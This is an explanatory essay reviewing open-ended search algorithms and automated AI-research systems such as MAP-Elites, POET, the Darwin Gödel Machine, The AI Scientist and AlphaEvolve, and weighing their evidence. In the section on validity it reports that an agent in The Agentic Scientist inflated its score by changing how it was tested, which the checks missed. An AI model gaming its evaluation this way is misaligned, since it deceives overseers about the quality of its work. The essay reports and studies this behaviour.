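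Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution and then improving it with an ordinary objective, or rewarding novelty and performance together. Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces, and that researchers have therefore proposed many ways to combine it with selection for performance.

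### Keeping the best of each kind

If every solution competes on one measure, unusual ones disappear early. Lehman and Stanley likened this to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears on speed. Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, instead keeps the best solution of each kind:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which solutions can differ, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells.
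2. The algorithm generates some random solutions and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, only the best stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
4. It measures the copy's performance and features. The copy takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the current occupant.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the time or computing budget runs out.

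Here is an invented grid for the electricity loop. The features are program length and the information the program mainly relies on. Each cell shows the error of the best program so far.

| | Mainly past demand | Mainly weather |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Long program | 7.0% | Empty |

The short weather program is the worst of the three. It predicts that demand falls steadily as the temperature rises, but people in this town also use a lot of electricity for cooling on hot days. A search that kept only the best program would drop it. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the only program in its cell.

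The algorithm first happens to pick the long program that uses past demand. The changed copy belongs in the same cell as the original but has a higher error, 7.2%, so the algorithm discards it. Next, the algorithm picks the weak weather program and gives it separate rules for hot and cold days. The result is longer, has an error of 6.0% and fills the empty cell. The algorithm then picks this new program and removes some unnecessary code. The shorter copy has an error of 6.8% and replaces the weak weather program it descends from.

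| | Mainly past demand | Mainly weather |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Long program | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The best program in the grid now descends from the one that was worst at the start.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a version of novelty search that includes local competition, and random sampling. The task was to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Every method had the same number of evaluations and 20 runs. As expected, MAP-Elites filled more cells than the others. It also found better single solutions than the ordinary algorithm, which optimises only for that. Most solutions came from a parent in the same region of the grid. But when Mouret and Clune traced four of the best solutions back to their origins, in what they called preliminary data, the family lines often crossed many regions.

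The Innovation Engine resembles an automated Picbreeder. It keeps the best image for each category that an image-recognition network knows, and tries every new image in all the categories. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) write in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the path to a good image often passes through categories that seem unrelated to it. Mouret and Clune report that searching all the cells together found better solutions than searching each one separately. This is much better evidence than the story of the car, because the separate searches show what happens without detours through other cells.

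*Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page by Mouret, lists several later uses of MAP-Elites, including in AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google. But the method still depends on the user's choice of features. The standard version also requires the user to set the grid's limits, as *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces* points out in introducing versions that expand those limits during the search. Once the grid is full, the algorithm can only improve solutions of kinds it already has.

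### Inventing problems along with solutions

Wang and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, designed POET to create new problems while solving them. Its problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps.

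POET creates new courses by making random changes to existing ones that a walker can already complete. To avoid courses that are too easy or too hard, it accepts a new one only if a walker already scores between 50 and 300 points on it, and it gives priority to the most novel. It trains each walker on its own course and regularly tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a walker does better on another course than the one trained there, it takes that walker's place. Once the population reaches its maximum size, POET removes the oldest courses to make room for new ones.

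In one run of POET, the walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch, which worked well enough that further training did not change it. POET then created a copy of the course with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. Later, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it became faster and used less energy. After the same amount of training, the walker that had practiced on stumps scored 349 on flat ground, compared with 309 for the crouching walker.

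In the first of three comparisons, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same training method. They made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. A walker needs 230 points to solve a course, but the best scores on three of them were only 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lose 100 points if they fall.

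The second comparison used a *curriculum*, a sequence of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest of three levels of difficulty but fell short on the two harder levels. In the third comparison, Wang and colleagues ran POET without moving walkers between courses, and it solved none of the courses at the hardest level.

The last result is the clearest evidence for stepping stones, since everything else about POET stayed the same. The curriculum comparison is less convincing, partly because the curriculum had to reach courses that POET had already solved, while POET had no preset target. Both had the same number of training steps, but POET's count included only the line of courses and walkers that led to the solution, not the other courses it was exploring at the same time. The comparison therefore did not match the compute used for POET's whole search,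 which took about ten days on 256 processor cores per run.

Earlier systems were limited by a lack of new problems. POET generates new ones, but only within a world with a few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020) reports that the original algorithm still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimisation.

### Judging what is interesting

POET can filter out problems that are too easy or too hard, but a problem of the right difficulty can still be pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that could spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways. The paper argues that formulas for interestingness fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A program rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations. People often recognise such variations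 at once, even if they cannot write down a rule for identifying them.

An obvious solution is to have a person judge what is interesting. Woolley and Stanley let a human user pick interesting behaviours on a screen while novelty search explored a deceptive maze. Nobody can look through every candidate in a search that runs for months, so OMNI uses a language model instead, which has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe what interests or bores them.

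OMNI trains an agent mostly on tasks with high *learning progress*, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick which others would be interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players collect materials and make tools. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. In Crafter and two other simulated environments, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

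*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to tasks that a language model writes as program code. The model first reads a few related tasks from the archive for ideas. After it writes a new task, a check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to add. *OMNI-EPIC* likens this process to a researcher reading some earlier work, having an idea and then checking the literature before publishing. The check helps because the archive soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

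Many researchers now favour using language models to guide open-ended search. Hughes and colleagues expect the models both to vary existing ideas and to choose which to pursue. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that open-ended systems used to be difficult to guide towards things people find meaningful, and that language models help because they have absorbed human preferences.

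But a model that learned what is interesting from past human work may reject ideas that depart from that work. If stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to, a model with conventional taste could mislead the search as much as the score did in the maze. OMNI reduces this risk a little by giving tasks judged boring a small chance of selection. The risk also depends on how a system uses the model's judgement. Rejecting a tenth version of the same task is fairly safe, but choosing the single most promising research idea requires foresight that, according to Stanley and Lehman, nobody has.

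The Crafter test cannot settle this objection. Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and anyone would agree that collecting wood again is dull. The test shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition. To test the objection, researchers would need ideas that experts once dismissed but that later proved important, and a model whose training data did not reveal that outcome.

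### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to AI agents themselves. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests and an archive instead.

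The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads a record of a task the parent failed and suggests one improvement, which the parent makes to its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The code changes affect the agent's tools, instructions and way of working, while its language model stays the same.

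The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well but have few children. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

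Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 cycles, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Among other changes, the agents had developed better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, as one would expect from the stepping-stone argument.

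To find out what caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with parts of the system missing or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

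The system made almost no progress without the archive but still achieved about 60% of the full gain without self-modification, so the archive seems to matter more than the agents' growing ability to improve themselves. However, the version without an archive is a weak baseline. It always continues from its latest working agent, even when that agent is worse than an earlier one, so a single bad change can set it back permanently.

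The version that always picks the best agent is a fairer test of whether stepping stones help, because it never loses its best result. It achieved about two thirds of the full gain, so by this comparison most of the archive's benefit comes from not losing good agents. Sometimes picking weaker agents added about another 10 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

These differences are uncertain. A difference of eight points on the Polyglot sample is only four tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they reported no repeated runs for SWE-bench or for the reduced versions. The full system also cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for either the version without an archive or the one without self-modification, so some of its advantage may come from extra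 computation.

The evidence that these gains generalize is mixed. On the complete Polyglot test, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, a smaller gain than on the sample used to guide the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, which did not use Polyglot, scored 28.9% on that test, which suggests its improvements were general. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Changing the language model inside the agents also gave uneven results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%, but on Polyglot the evolved agent led by only 36.8% to 35.6%.

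SWE-bench scores are less informative now than they were in 2025. Zhang and colleagues already thought it likely that language models had seen the tasks in training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly for this reason and partly because many of the tests it examined rejected correct answers. All the versions used the same language model and the same tasks, so these problems do not explain away the difference between them. But they make it harder to know how much of the rise from 20% to 50% would carry over to new programming problems.

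The Darwin Gödel Machine passes the test of descent, because each agent's code is a modified version of its parent's. It does less well on continuation, because people chose the tasks and the agents cannot change them or the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the agents, much as POET does with its courses, but they did not try this. They also leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

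A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses how to choose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it guides the search with a measure for a whole *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A weak agent can then rank highly if its descendants do well. This comes closer to measuring the value of a stepping stone directly, but a new agent has no descendants yet, so the system has to use computation on it before it can learn that value.

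## How much of The AI Scientist's loop has been run?

The AI Scientist has repeated the early parts of its cycle many times, but neither the 2024 paper nor the *Nature* article describes a run in which finished papers and their reviews guided new research over many generations. The system borrows the idea of a growing archive from open-ended algorithms such as MAP-Elites. Its archive mostly holds untested ideas, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive holds working agents that have already been tested.

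### From an idea to a paper

A person first chooses an area of machine learning. A language model then reads an archive of earlier research ideas and writes variations or extensions of them, and each new idea goes into the archive. Lu and colleagues call the model a *mutation operator*, a term from evolutionary computing for whatever turns an existing solution into a changed copy. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The model also rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

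The same model that generated an idea then judges whether it is new, using up to ten rounds of searches on Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. The system discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

The system can run experiments in two modes. In the *template-based* mode, people supply a small working program, for example one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A coding assistant called Aider edits this program and runs up to five experiments in a row, using the results of each to plan the next. If an experiment crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times.

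The *template-free* version writes its own starting program and then explores a tree of experiments. Each node in the tree is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. The system picks several nodes at a time and creates a new version of each, either by fixing an error or by trying to improve on the result. The search has four stages:

1. Get a simple version of the experiment to work.
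2. Tune the *hyperparameters*, settings such as how large a step the model takes each time it learns from its errors.
3. Carry out the main research plan.
4. Run *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. In one example from Lu and colleagues' supplement, the system tested a method to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading clues, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. It began with coloured digits, added coloured pictures of clothing in the second stage and tinted photographs in the third, and varied parts of the method in the fourth. Each stage built on code from the one before.

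The same example also shows that such records can be wrong. In the third stage, one variant of the method did clearly worse than ordinary training on the photographs, with an accuracy of 71.1% on the most difficult group of images, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training. Yet according to the automatically written summary of the plots, this variant made the classifier more robust. An agent that relied on the summary instead of the numbers would start its next project from a false result.

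After the experiments finish, the system writes a paper from its notes and plots, searching the literature for work to cite. The automated reviewer then writes five reviews and combines them into a single decision. A template-free project usually takes from several hours to 15 hours.

### The step that the 2024 runs skipped

| Part of the cycle | What the next attempt starts from | How far the reported runs went |
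|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Earlier ideas in the archive | About 50 new ideas per run in 2024 |
| Experiments | Code, results and errors from the same project | Up to 5 experiments, or 57 tree nodes for the workshop papers |
| Writing | Earlier drafts of the same paper | Several rounds of corrections |
| New projects | Finished papers and their reviews | Skipped in 2024; no such run in the *Nature* article |

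The original design did include the last row. After each review, the finished idea and the reviewer's feedback were meant to enter the archive, so that the model could consider them when proposing new ideas. In practice, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, which let them run many projects in parallel and pay for idea generation only once.

The paper also reports no drop in the average review score when feedback from finished papers was left out. This might suggest that the feedback wasn't valuable, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and a run of 50 ideas leaves little time for a line of research to develop. The feedback may also have been too thin to help, since a score of 4 out of 10 gives a model very little information about why a project failed.

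The template-free version has a similar gap. Its prompt for new ideas includes a list of the system's earlier proposals and an instruction to propose something different. The prompt that Lu and colleagues print has no place for experimental results. The list can help the model avoid repeating a proposal, but it doesn't show which ideas failed or produced surprising results.

One of the 2024 papers, about *diffusion models*, shows what a second generation might have done. These models generate data, usually images, by learning to remove noise. The AI Scientist split one into two branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. This reduced the error by 12.8% on one simple dataset but raised it from 0.090 to 0.093 on another, which the paper wrongly called a "3.3% improvement".

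Lu and colleagues doubted the paper's explanation for the successful result. They thought the new design probably worked like a *mixture of experts*, an established type of network whose parts specialise in different inputs. They wrote that a sensible supervisor might advise the system to refocus the project on that possibility, which is the kind of step a working loop would take by itself. The system produced another paper about a diffusion model with two experts, but it had generated its ideas without waiting for reviews, so the second paper could not have been a response to a review of the first.

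Lu and colleagues also found that different runs, and even different language models, often produced very similar ideas. They suggested that letting the system follow up its best ideas directly might solve this, and listed that as future work.

### What came out of the 2024 runs

The 2024 experiments covered diffusion models, small language models and *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Four language models each worked on all three topics. The table gives the combined results across topics.

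| Language model | Ideas | Judged novel by the same model | Experiments completed | Papers completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 |

Only about half of the 616 ideas led to completed experiments, and those were not necessarily correct. Lu and colleagues warn that the system sometimes implemented an idea wrongly in ways that were hard to notice, and that a few of the language-model projects gained an unfair advantage because information about later text leaked into the prediction. They advise readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

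The novelty check let most ideas through. For instance, GPT-4o approved all 51 of its ideas about grokking. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent evaluation, criticised the system for weak novelty checks as well as failed experiments. This suggests that the pass rate was high because the check was weak, not because the ideas were new.

The language models in these runs are now old, and newer ones are far better at programming, so the coding failures are a poor guide to what such a system could do today. Newer models still seem to judge novelty poorly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of more recent agents on machine-learning problems, found that they routinely presented standard techniques as creative ideas. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a well-known way of gradually lowering the learning rate as a breakthrough. The agents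 started with diverse ideas but ended up mostly tuning hyperparameters and combining existing models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on questions from human research projects and the researchers behind those projects assessed the results. The agents used hundreds of hours of computing time on real experiments without trouble and made a few minor findings that the assessors considered relevant, but they did not substantively answer either question. They also settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, although their instructions set a minimum time for early exploration. Neither study tested The AI Scientist, but both suggest that agents' improved programming ability has not solved the problem of choosing what to work on.

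### The peer-review test

The AI Scientist's best-known result is a paper that passed human peer review. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on negative results and other disappointments in deep learning. The organisers agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

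The researchers gave the template-free version the workshop's theme and did not edit its papers, but they picked the most promising results at every stage. They chose the final three papers based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and the formatting was right. The test therefore shows what the system could produce with expert selection, but doesn't measure the quality of its typical paper.

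One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as they had planned from the start for any successful paper. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to show a real difference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at most one would get in about 22% of the time. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

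This was an achievement for a fully automated system, and the test was unusually careful because the reviewers did not know which papers were AI-generated. But it tested only individual papers, not whether later papers could build on them.

### Better models and more experiments

Lu and colleagues also report that papers scored higher when the system used more recent language models and when it ran more experiments. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models a "scaling law" and takes it as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

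Both trends rely on scores from the automated reviewer, which accepted about half of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers had rejected. The language model writing the papers may just have become better at producing ones that another language model rates highly. The scores carry some information, but they cannot establish that the findings became more reliable or more important.

The samples were also small. For each language model, the average comes from three or six papers, based on three ideas. To measure the effect of more experiments, Lu and colleagues gave the tree search a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes in its last two stages. Each average comes from 30 reviews, five for each of six papers, again based on three ideas. Repeated reviews of the same paper show how consistent the reviewer is, but they don't replace more papers, so the trend is more uncertain than it would be if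 each review had covered a different paper.

Even if both trends are real, neither is evidence that the loop works. More nodes allow a deeper search within one project, and newer language models improve every project whether or not the archive contains anything useful. A loop that accumulates knowledge should produce better work in later generations with the same language model and budget per project.

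### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI's next system comes closer to such a loop. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they stay close to familiar ideas, and tend towards "myopic hill-climbing", meaning they take whichever small step improves the score right away. The new system can work by itself or as a tool for human researchers.

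Each research campaign starts with a program to improve and another program that scores it. Several agents, called workers, then go through repeated cycles:

1. A worker reads the results, failures and conclusions in a shared memory.
2. An agent writes down a hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements that the experiment must meet.
3. Another agent tests the hypothesis by changing the worker's best program so far.
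4. If the new program works correctly and scores higher, it becomes the worker's new best program.
5. The worker adds its conclusions to the shared memory.

Results from earlier cycles in a campaign shape later ideas, which they did not in the 2024 runs. At the end of the campaign, the system runs ablations on the best program and writes a paper, and the next campaign starts from a new task. The fourth step is also a hill-climbing rule, because a worker never continues from a program that scores worse than its current best. The shared memory may preserve a useful idea from a failed attempt, but no later attempt starts from the failed program.

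This worked well in one campaign, which started from Doc-to-LoRA, a published method that converts a document into small adjustments to a language model so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. For long documents, the method makes separate adjustments for each section and merges them, which can make the model mix up facts. In the test, the model had to find one four-digit number among several in a long text.

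In a run of 40 cycles with Claude, the system tried redesigning the network, adding training goals and changing how it weighted the sections, but none of these changes raised accuracy above 51.7%. Making the merging depend on the question raised accuracy to 90.8%. Two further changes, which helped find the relevant text and kept sentences whole, raised it to 98.0%. These later changes added to the earlier gain, so progress accumulated within the run. Lange and colleagues leave open whether the method works beyond this artificial task.

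In another campaign, the system improved a program for training a language model to solve math problems. Over 50 cycles, accuracy on the problems used to guide the search rose from about 52.7% to 71.9% in the best run. On separate test problems, it rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%. These gains came mostly from combining techniques that other researchers had already published, which is useful but also fits the diagnosis of a narrow range of ideas.

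To find out what the shared memory contributed, Lange and colleagues ran the same task with two workers that could not see each other's results. The workers that shared results improved faster, but the best final scores were not significantly different. With only three runs of each version, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit from sharing. It also doesn't show how much inheritance helps, because even the separated workers could build on their own earlier programs.

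Human researchers used a development version of the system for a paper accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The paper was about Error Diffusion, a way to train neural networks without *backpropagation*, the standard method for calculating how each connection should change. The system extended Error Diffusion from problems with two categories to problems with many. The researchers then moved the best version to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards, and the system adapted the method to that setting.

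The researchers also checked the results, removed citations that did not support the text and corrected an exaggerated claim. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. This is evidence that the system can help experts produce publishable research, but people decided to carry a result into a new area, a decision that a self-sustaining loop would have to make itself.

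### The four tests

The AI Scientist meets the *descent* criterion only within a single project, where later experiments start from the code of earlier ones. Its ideas also build on earlier ideas, but that is a weak form of inheritance when nobody has tested the earlier ideas. The Agentic Scientist does better because it carries results from one cycle to the next, though only until the campaign ends.

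The evidence on *validity* is mixed. The paper that passed peer review was one of only three, all hand-picked. The Agentic Scientist has stronger evidence, including the separate mathematics test. It also used one simulated robot to develop an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard algorithm, CMA-ES, on five of seven other control tasks. But in two of three runs with one combination of agent and model, the agent inflated the program's score by changing how it was tested. The automatic checks missed this, and Lange and colleagues found it only by inspecting the programs by hand.

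*Advantage* is unknown for both systems. Of the two relevant comparisons, one in 2024 removed reviews and one in 2026 removed shared memory. Both found no clear difference in final quality, but neither removed all inheritance while keeping the compute the same.

The AI Scientist has no result on *continuation* because it does not report the many generations that the test requires. The system's ideas are similar across runs, which is a bad sign, although the ability to follow up results might change that. The Agentic Scientist can make several advances in a row on a fixed task, but it has not shown that one finished campaign can lead it to the next.

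The missing experiment would not have been especially expensive. At the 2024 cost of about $15 per paper, ten generations of 50 papers would have come to roughly $7,500. A control set of 500 papers, produced without access to earlier results, would have cost about the same. Getting experts to judge whether the later papers were better would probably have been the harder part.

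## How far do loops get with a score to improve?

For some problems, a script can evaluate results much better than an automated reviewer can. It can quickly and consistently count the multiplications in an algorithm, time a training run or check a proof. Loops built around such scores have produced the strongest results so far, and there is also better evidence on whether those results build on one another.

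### Program search

*Program search* needs a store of programs, a language model that edits them and a verifier that scores them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch made the method well known in 2023 by using it to find new mathematical objects. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which works as follows:

1. A person writes the scoring program and a first solution, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that the system may change.
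2. The system picks a parent from its database of programs, together with a few other programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, normally as a list of passages to find and replace.
4. The system makes the changes and runs the new program on a small test. Programs that do well go on to harder tests.
5. Promising programs enter the database with their scores, and the next round begins.

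The system chooses parents using a mixture of MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind, and *islands*, separate populations that evolve mostly on their own. Both help keep an early high-scoring program from displacing unusual ones. Users can also supply several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when only one score mattered, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores give the language model more varied examples.

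FunSearch could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of attempts by small language models, and larger models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of attempts and gets better results with better language models. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen on which AlphaEvolve did, in addition to AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication and on practical problems at Google.

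### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, found 56 years later, was the first that took fewer than 49 and could be reused on larger matrices in the same way, except in a special arithmetic with only two numbers.

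It evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than searching for the method directly. The starting point was a standard optimiser that adjusts a set of numbers until they form a valid multiplication scheme. The verifier ran each version of the program from several random starting points and rounded the numbers to make the scheme exact. It then recorded the fewest multiplications the program had reached and how often it had reached that number. The second measurement can show progress even when the first has not improved. The final program came from 15 successive edits, which among other things added random noise to widen the search and a penalty for numbers that were far from whole or half numbers.

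The same approach improved the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes. Others have since refined the 48-multiplication method, and a catalogue at the Université de Lille lists a variant that uses the same number of multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers. So later work built on an AI result outside the loop that produced it.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems of finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering an upper bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, beating the previous record of 592, and several agents working together later improved on its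 result.

Many of these solutions came from a series of search programs. Each new program received the best object found so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments. Within a run, each program clearly built on the work of earlier ones. This progress stops when the object cannot get any better, which Novikov and colleagues think is already true of many of the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched the record.

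### Does inheritance help?

Novikov and colleagues compared the full AlphaEvolve system with a "no evolution" version, a comparison that is missing for The AI Scientist. In the "no evolution" version, the language model received the same initial program every time instead of programs from the database. With equal compute and three runs of each version, the full system did significantly better on both tasks tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one.

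This is close to the test of advantage, and AlphaEvolve passes it on these tasks, but the control was easy to beat. The winning matrix program was 15 edits away from the starting program, so a version that always went back to the start had little chance of reaching it. Current agents can spend hours on one attempt, running code and correcting their own mistakes. A fair control today would let each separate attempt do the same.

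AlphaEvolve also did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small language model, lacked background information about the problem, or could edit just one function. Its success therefore depends on the quality of the model as well as on the archive.

### Gains inside Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, where it is easier to see whether a better score means a better result. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run which job. A bad fit can leave a machine with spare processors but no free memory, so it cannot take on more work. AlphaEvolve used a simulator and past workloads to evolve a short formula for ranking the machines. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across its data centres. It recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

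In another case, AlphaEvolve improved the rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces when training Gemini, Google's language model. The engineers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the loop slightly sped up the training of its own main component, though a 1% saving would barely change the next round.

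These results meet the standard of validity well because they held up on unused data and, for the data centres, in daily operation. Not every success added much. In a circuit for Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove, but software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

Several groups have built open versions of the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with equal budgets. The approach evidently does not depend on one company's system. Its applications are also spreading. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption that lets computers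 work on data without decrypting it.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and its training code. A second file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and measures the result. A third contains a person's instructions in plain English.

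Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures its *validation loss*, which is how badly it predicts text it did not train on. If an edit lowers the loss, the agent keeps it and continues from there. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the previous version. The loss is still an in-loop score, so the agent can overfit to it even though the model does not train on the validation text.

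Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on nanochat, his small language-model project. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports 700 experiments and 20 useful changes, a success rate of about 3%. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List) gives an earlier tally of 29 kept changes out of 276 experiments.

*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports Karpathy as saying that the improvements added up and carried over from the 12-layer model used in the search to a 24-layer model. On the larger model, the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. This speedup is better evidence than the loss itself, because the agent had not used the larger model to choose its edits.

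Karpathy later reported a second round that built on the first, starting from the improved program and reducing the time to 1.65 hours. But he had also changed the instructions, telling the agent to look for ideas in a project where people had spent almost two years speeding up the training of a similar model. Some of the agent's most substantial changes, including new connections inside the network, came from that project.

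Shortly before the first round, Karpathy and another contributor replaced the training data, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That saved twice as much time as both rounds of autoresearch together. The agent could not have made this change in the published version of autoresearch, because the data are in the file that the agent may not edit.

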